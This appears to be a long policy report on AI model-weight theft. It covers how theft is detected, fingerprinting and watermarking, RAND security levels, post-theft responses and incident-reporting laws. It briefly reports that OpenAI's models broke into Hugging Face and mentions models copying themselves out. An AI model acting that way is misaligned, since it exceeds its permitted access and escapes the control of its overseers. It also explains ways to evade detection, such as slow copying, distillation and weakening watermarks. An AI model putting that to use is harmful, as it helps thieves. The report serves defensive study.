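A transfer this large should stand out from a model's normal output, because text takes up so little data. If a server produces 1,000 tokens a second at about 4 bytes each, a thousand such servers send only about 32 megabits a second. A thief copying the model at 100 megabits a second would send about three times as much as all of them combined.

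Theft can be hard to distinguish from normal work because developers also move huge files for legitimate reasons, such as copying a new model to another data centre. Copying slowly makes a thief harder to notice, but at 1 megabit a second a terabyte would take three months, and the thief would have to go undetected the whole time. Smirnov made the same trade-off when he stole uranium from the Podolsk plant.

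An insider may avoid the network by carrying a model out on a portable drive. Nuclear plants can check people and vehicles for radiation as they leave. *1997 Update for the Applications Guide to Vehicle SNM Monitors* (York and Fehlau, 1997) describes equipment for this, from hand-held units to large automatic gates. To catch a stolen model, a guard would have to search for the drive itself and then read it to learn whether it held a model.

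### On a disk

A model on an unplugged disk emits nothing that could identify it. Once police have seized the disk, they can calculate a hash, a short code derived from every bit of a file, and compare it with the original's. A match identifies an exact copy almost with certainty, but Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that any change to the weights changes the hash. Encryption would also defeat the comparison, unless the police could get the key.

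### While the model runs

Running a model takes chips and electricity, but most research on finding hidden computing sites is about countries that might secretly train models in breach of a treaty. Those sites would be far larger than a thief would need to run a stolen model.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare sites by size, counting in Nvidia H100 chips:

| Site | Power | Visible from outside? |
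|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | About 10 megawatts | Usually, because a small building has unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 chips | About 1 megawatt | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel |
| 100 chips | About 100 kilowatts | No distinctive sign, and it fits in a 12-metre container |

The first row relies heavily on one analysis of satellite images, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The row also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it underground or under the sea.

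Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s with their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use that much power steadily day and night, so a site with its own meter would be easy to flag. British Columbia provides a good precedent. Cannabis growers there were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites of roughly this size. The electricity company compared the power entering each part of the grid with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

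The same method would be much less effective against someone running a stolen model. By Parshall's figures, one eight-chip server needs about 13 kilowatts, and its owner can turn it off at night. It could also share a meter with a factory, which Parshall says the grid data would not reveal directly. Even a successful search would find only a computer, because electricity use does not reveal which model is running. A thief who rents chips from a cloud company would have no unusual electricity use of their own to detect.

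Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory, by inspection or location checks, rather than searching for secret data centres. Tracking is easier because the industry has few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. But the other 4.5 million would fill more than half a million eight-chip servers, and a thief could also run a stolen model on chips whose owner is known.

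### Comparing the weights

An owner has the best chance of detecting or tracing a stolen model when the thief publishes it or sells access to it. If the suspect model's weights are available, the owner can compare them with the original's. A number-by-number comparison is easy to defeat, because a thief can rearrange the parts of a model and adjust the connections to match without changing its answers. Researchers therefore compare patterns, called weight fingerprints, that survive such rearrangement.

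*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for detecting whether one model was derived from another. The method correctly classified all 150 pairs tested, of which 60 were related and 90 unrelated. It still worked on a model that had been further trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, far more training than most thieves could afford.

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the difference between two models as an angle. Identical models are 0 degrees apart, and unrelated ones are almost 90. Ordinary fine-tuned models were typically about 8 degrees from their parents. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, the method found 82 of 83 known parent–child pairs. The missed pair included a small Llama model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one and then training it on larger models' outputs. The method is weaker on models that have had long further training, which typically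 moved them about 83 degrees from their parents.

Weight fingerprints cannot detect distillation. A student model trained from scratch on a stolen model's answers has new weights, so Ritch's test places it as far from its teacher as any unrelated model. Thakur and Khoury's test also treats such students as unrelated. The student's weight file did not come from the teacher's, so both results are correct, but a thief could use them to appear innocent.

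The tests may also be easier than real cases. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, warn that most evaluations are done on models after fine-tuning, when detection is easier, and could give a false sense of safety. Ritch did not test Spanner against anyone trying to hide a model's origin. Thakur and Khoury tried several disguises that leave a model's answers unchanged, and their score held up, but their method works only on models with the same basic dimensions.

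False matches are a serious problem for anyone who searches widely. Ritch counted about 442,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in November 2026. A test that wrongly matched 1% of them would flag about 4,400 unrelated models along with the stolen one. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, and their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. It made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons, though that result is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a more rigorous test for some models, which calculates exactly how unlikely a resemblance would be if two models had started training independently.

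It can also be hard to settle in public whether a match shows copying. In July 2025, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral body could repeat it. Qwen2.5-14B was open-weight, so the dispute was about credit and licensing. A match with an unreleased model would be much stronger evidence of theft.

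### Comparing the answers

A thief can sell access to a stolen model without revealing its weights, so the owner may have only the model's answers as evidence. Users recognised Mistral's leaked "miqu" model by the style of its answers. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical test of a model's answers in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*. They put questions to the suspect model, then calculated how likely the original would have been to produce each word of the replies. The suspect probably derives from the original if the original assigns these replies higher probabilities than several unrelated models do, and if those probabilities follow a similar pattern to the ones it assigns to its own replies.

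With a threshold that wrongly matched 3% of unrelated models, this test detected all the models derived from Qwen2.5-7B but only 54% of those derived from Llama 3.1-8B. An older method detected 74% of the Llama group. An owner would therefore be wise to use several tests and to treat a negative result as weak evidence that a model was not derived from theirs.

Owners can also mark a model before it is stolen. Some train it to give a secret reply to a secret question. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists ways to weaken such marks, including filtering the replies, further training and distillation. *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version survives fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to remove it. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the owner can also tell which customer a leaked copy came from.

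Other watermarks slightly change which words the model tends to choose, so its ordinary text carries a statistical pattern. The pattern has to be built into the weights, or a thief could leave out the software that adds it. *OpenStamp* (2026) introduces one such watermark and finds that it and its rivals weaken with further training. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tests OpenStamp on two small models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a newer watermark for models that divide their work among many specialised parts.

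| Test | What the owner needs | Result | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprint (Zeng and colleagues) | The suspect's weights | All 150 pairs correct | Still worked after 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Weight fingerprint (Ritch) | The suspect's weights | 82 of 83 related pairs found | Much weaker after long training |
| Answer comparison (Yang and colleagues) | Replies to chosen questions | 54–100% of derived models caught | Not reported separately by length of training |
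| OpenStamp watermark (Shekhar and colleagues) | Text from the suspect | 86–95% of texts detected after compression or pruning | 29% and 12% of texts after 500 steps |
| Newer watermark (*WoE Wrote It?*) | Text from the suspect | Faded more slowly than two older watermarks | 60% and 66% of texts after 1,000 steps |

Five hundred steps is a small amount of training, so a thief could easily weaken the OpenStamp watermark. But the percentages for watermarks are shares of texts, and an owner may be able to collect many texts from the same suspect. Shekhar and colleagues found no false detections in 500 texts from each unmarked model, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.6%. If the watermark had faded until only 12% of texts tested positive, an owner who collected 200 texts would find about 24 positives, compared with about one from an unmarked model, which would be convincing evidence.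 A single fraudulent email, which may be all a victim has, would not be enough.

### How long discovery takes

| Loss | Time until the owner or authorities knew | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs at Palomares, 1966 | Hours | The crash |
| Caesium in Goiânia, 1987 | About two weeks after the theft | Illness |
| Uranium from Podolsk, 1992 | Months | An arrest for another theft |
| Undeclared uranium in Syria | About 19 years, for inspectors | A letter from a new government |
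| Shells under Spring Valley | About 75 years | A utility trench |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Days at most | A public download link |
| Incomplete weights at Fireworks AI, 2026 | About five weeks after the company noticed the intruder | An investigation |
| Google's chip designs, 2022–23 | About 19 months after the first upload | The thief's start-up |

AI losses look fairly quick to discover in this table, partly because a model that a thief kept secret would not appear in it. The nuclear and chemical cases have a similar bias, though a hidden shell, unlike a hidden file, may eventually injure someone or turn up in a trench.

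The IAEA's deadlines for detecting diversion of nuclear material depend partly on stocktaking, which would not reveal a copied model because the original is still there. The evidence is in the access records, and the intruder may have finished long before anyone reads them. Mandiant reported that in the breaches it investigated in 2024, intruders went undiscovered for a median of 11 days. In that time, someone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could copy almost 12 terabytes. If Google had deleted its network records after 90 days, it would have had no log of Linwei Ding's main theft by the time it checked.

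## What can be done before and after a model is stolen?

A developer can never be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen model, so most of the useful work has to happen before the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. Drawing on interviews with about 30 specialists, it sets out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before.

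### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, software updates, records of access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys stored separately, outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
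| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 is the first to deal with insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a developer that has reached only level 2.

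The extra layers keep one mistake from exposing the weights. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer. Two layers would let through 9% of attempts, four less than 1%, and eight less than 0.01%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, so they would not apply if one administrator's password opened all eight.

A limit on outgoing data can slow a theft because a model is much larger than the answers it produces. If hardware capped a server at 64 kilobits a second, twice what it needs to send 1,000 tokens a second, a thief would need about four years to extract a one-terabyte model. A thief who controlled 100 such servers could finish in about two weeks, so the developer would also have to limit the total across all servers. Some of RAND's specialists thought these limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves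 and would badly disrupt normal work.

The specialists also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

### Where developers say they stand

Developers mostly publish targets, which don't prove what they have achieved. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 sets a "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on it, explains that this is RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The commentary welcomes the change but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. An earlier version of the framework reserved level 4 for models that could do all the work of any team of Google's AI researchers,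 according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said that models above a certain level of danger must be "highly protected" against thieves who do not work for a state, a standard close to RAND's level 3. The company has since become more cautious about promising anything higher. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap. When Anthropic introduced this split, it argued that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone.

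METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every policy it studied, including OpenAI's, promised better protection of weights as models became more dangerous. Such promises are hard for outsiders to check.

### Can a company keep out the strongest states?

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and a developer would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the specialists thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

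Developers still have good reason to try to prevent theft. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 ordinary operations a year but can give top priority to only a handful. A state would have to use one of those top-priority operations to steal a model from a developer at level 4, and it might prefer to use it on a military target.

Better security also matters more when attackers try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Cutting the chance per attempt to 1% lowers that chance to about 10%.

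A developer could also protect some models better than others. It could keep an unreleased model on a completely isolated network, which is not possible for a model that serves customers over the internet. This isolation would make the researchers' work somewhat harder.

Governments could also try to deter theft. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. But deterrence requires the victim to notice the theft and identify the thief, and both are difficult when the thief has only copied a file.

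### Protecting ideas as well as weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques that make models better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance. An idea that halves a rival's computing needs is therefore worth about eight months of that progress.

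Many employees need to know these ideas, and any of them can reveal one in a conference talk or at a dinner. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. The first two levels are again mostly good practice. The third adds formal classification of documents and a programme for detecting insider threats. The top two may require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel.

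A company can protect its weights and its ideas at different levels. It might choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the ideas if it thinks a thief is more likely to want the weights. This would be sensible for a developer worried about terrorists, who could use a finished model but would struggle to train one. It would be less suitable for a developer worried about a rival superpower.

### What to do after a theft

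| Loss | Response | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | Revoke access | Anthropic banned state-sponsored hackers' accounts in 2025 | The accounts stopped working, but a few attacks had already succeeded |
| Stolen passwords or keys | Change them | Fireworks AI and its customers, 2026 | This closed the route but did not retrieve copied data |
| Public leak | Send takedown requests | Meta, 2023 | LLaMA remained easy to find |
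| Theft by an insider | Prosecute | Linwei Ding, convicted in 2026 | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| Stolen hacking ability | Warn defenders and patch likely targets | Microsoft's fix in 2017, before the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools | WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers |
| Stolen weights that need large servers | Restrict computing power | No public case involving a stolen model | Unknown |

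A developer should start with the responses it can carry out alone. It can change keys and close accounts within hours, while a prosecution takes years. If it cannot rule out from its logs that an intruder copied the weights, it should warn people without waiting for proof.

The owner can also use its own copy of the model to search for the flaws that the thief's copy would find, then tell whoever can fix them. In the earlier example, defenders who fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month still had about 350 left after a year. If the warning doubled that rate to 20%, about 115 would be left. Nobody is known to have done this after a theft, though Firefox's developers did similar work when Anthropic gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

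If a model can help with biological weapons, its developer could warn health agencies and companies that make DNA to order, but the warning would protect people much more slowly.

Warning defenders also means admitting the theft to at least some people. A company may fear lawsuits or a fall in its share price, and the thief would learn from a public announcement that the owner knows. A private warning to the makers of the most important software would avoid some of these problems.

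Restricting computing power would mean asking cloud companies to look for the stolen model's users, or making chips harder to buy. This would mainly hinder large operations, since a small group may need only one server.

Work on responding to theft is less advanced than work on preventing it. RAND's 2024 report left out planning for the aftermath of a theft. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked shared incident-response plans third among the most cost-effective priorities, which suggests the field could make progress fairly cheaply.

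### Switching off a hosted model

A company can shut off a hosted model within a day. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the order applied even to foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that day, according to Kahn (2026).

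Later that month the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 because customers had never held the weights. Withdrawing a hosted model is a good response to misuse by customers, but it could be a bad response to theft. If someone had already stolen Fable 5, the shutdown would have cut off every customer, including those using it to find and fix software flaws, while the thief's copy kept running.

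### Who has to hear about a theft?

California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting AI incidents, but those rules treat stolen weights very differently. The table is based on the California law, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025); the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI.

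| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable losses of weights | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration (copying out) of weights |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
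| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 5 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
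| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act |

Under both state laws, a developer whose complete frontier model was stolen could have no duty to report the theft itself until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour rule does not clearly close this gap, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft of weights meets that definition only once it has caused death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophe and some kinds of deception by a model, but a quiet theft would not usually involve either. By the time someone was hurt, investigators might be unable to link the injury to the stolen weights.

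New York's original law went further, covering the compromise or release of weights if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Legislators replaced this provision with California's wording in 2026. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

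The EU code is the only one of the three that covers a theft with no known victim. It also applies when the developer suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood", which matters because proof of copying can be hard to find. The wording is awkward because the reporting duty arises when the "involvement" of a model led to the breach, which fits a model that copies itself out better than one that a human steals. But the code mentions exfiltration in general as well as by the model itself, so it is probably meant to include ordinary theft. Developers who sign must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

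None of these rules would have applied to the three known leaks of complete private weights, even if they had existed at the time. A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

*Operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens*

Training the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens took an estimated 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly 200 times as many. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk and so needs the strictest treatment. The NovelAI and Mistral models were also well below these thresholds.

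California's law has already failed to cover a serious incident. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them and let outside investigators in. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger law.

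Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, support California's approach but say the state still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state rules may not last, because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

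### What would an AI incident database need?

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database is useful largely because states report losses that hurt nobody. An AI counterpart limited to thefts that caused injuries would be nearly empty, so it would need to include thefts without known harm, suspected thefts and perhaps failed attempts. The EU code's list of required details would be a good start. It includes the dates, the model, the chain of events and the developer's response. A record of stolen weights should also show whether the file was complete, whether it was encrypted, and whether the thief could have the key.

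A neutral host could also keep a fingerprint of each developer's weights and compare it with suspect models without publishing either. No such host was available to settle the dispute over whether Huawei had copied Alibaba's model. The host would become a target for thieves, so it should store only the fingerprints.

Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than it is for the IAEA, whose database has many participating states. Only a few companies train frontier models, so readers might easily identify the company in an anonymous entry. California will face this problem when it begins publishing anonymised summaries, which it plans to do from 2027. One solution would be to give full reports to governments and affected defenders, and publish only totals covering several years.

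An entry for a stolen model would have to stay open even after police recovered a copy. The host could review it every few months to check whether free models had caught up, defenders had patched the likely targets, or anyone had seen the stolen model in use.

Companies would also need a reason to report. Protection from some lawsuits might encourage them, but it could also stop people harmed by a careless developer from suing. A legal duty would be more reliable, provided inspectors could check access logs.

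### Objections to strict custody

Security can slow research. RAND's specialists disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and workplace culture, and protecting ideas would restrict daily work more than protecting a file. A company that adopts level 5 for everything might fall behind one that does not. This is a good reason to save the strictest measures for the most dangerous models, but not to skip level 3, since a company can adopt most of its measures and still operate normally.

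Secrecy can also hide mistakes from outsiders. Researchers can in principle test a model through a controlled connection or inside the developer's building, without taking the weights away, but the company decides what they may examine. Mission Local reports that the investigators of OpenAI's July incident agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Protecting the weights did not require that restriction, so some suspicion is warranted when a developer cites security to limit outside scrutiny. Legislators could give independent auditors a right of access and hold them to the same security rules as staff.

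A more political objection is that strict custody concentrates power. If only a few companies hold the best models, they and their governments decide who can use them. The June 2026 order is an example, since one department's decision led to customers worldwide losing access overnight. But theft is a bad remedy, because a thief who keeps the model secret gives power to one more group, which nobody elected or regulates. Critics of concentrated power have a stronger case for laws on who gets access, and for limits on what a government can order, than for weak security.

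Open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. If governments banned them all, defenders would lose a valuable tool. RAND's levels do not require a ban, since there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. The difficult decision is whether to publish a particular model. A developer that does can at least warn the people most likely to be attacked before releasing it.
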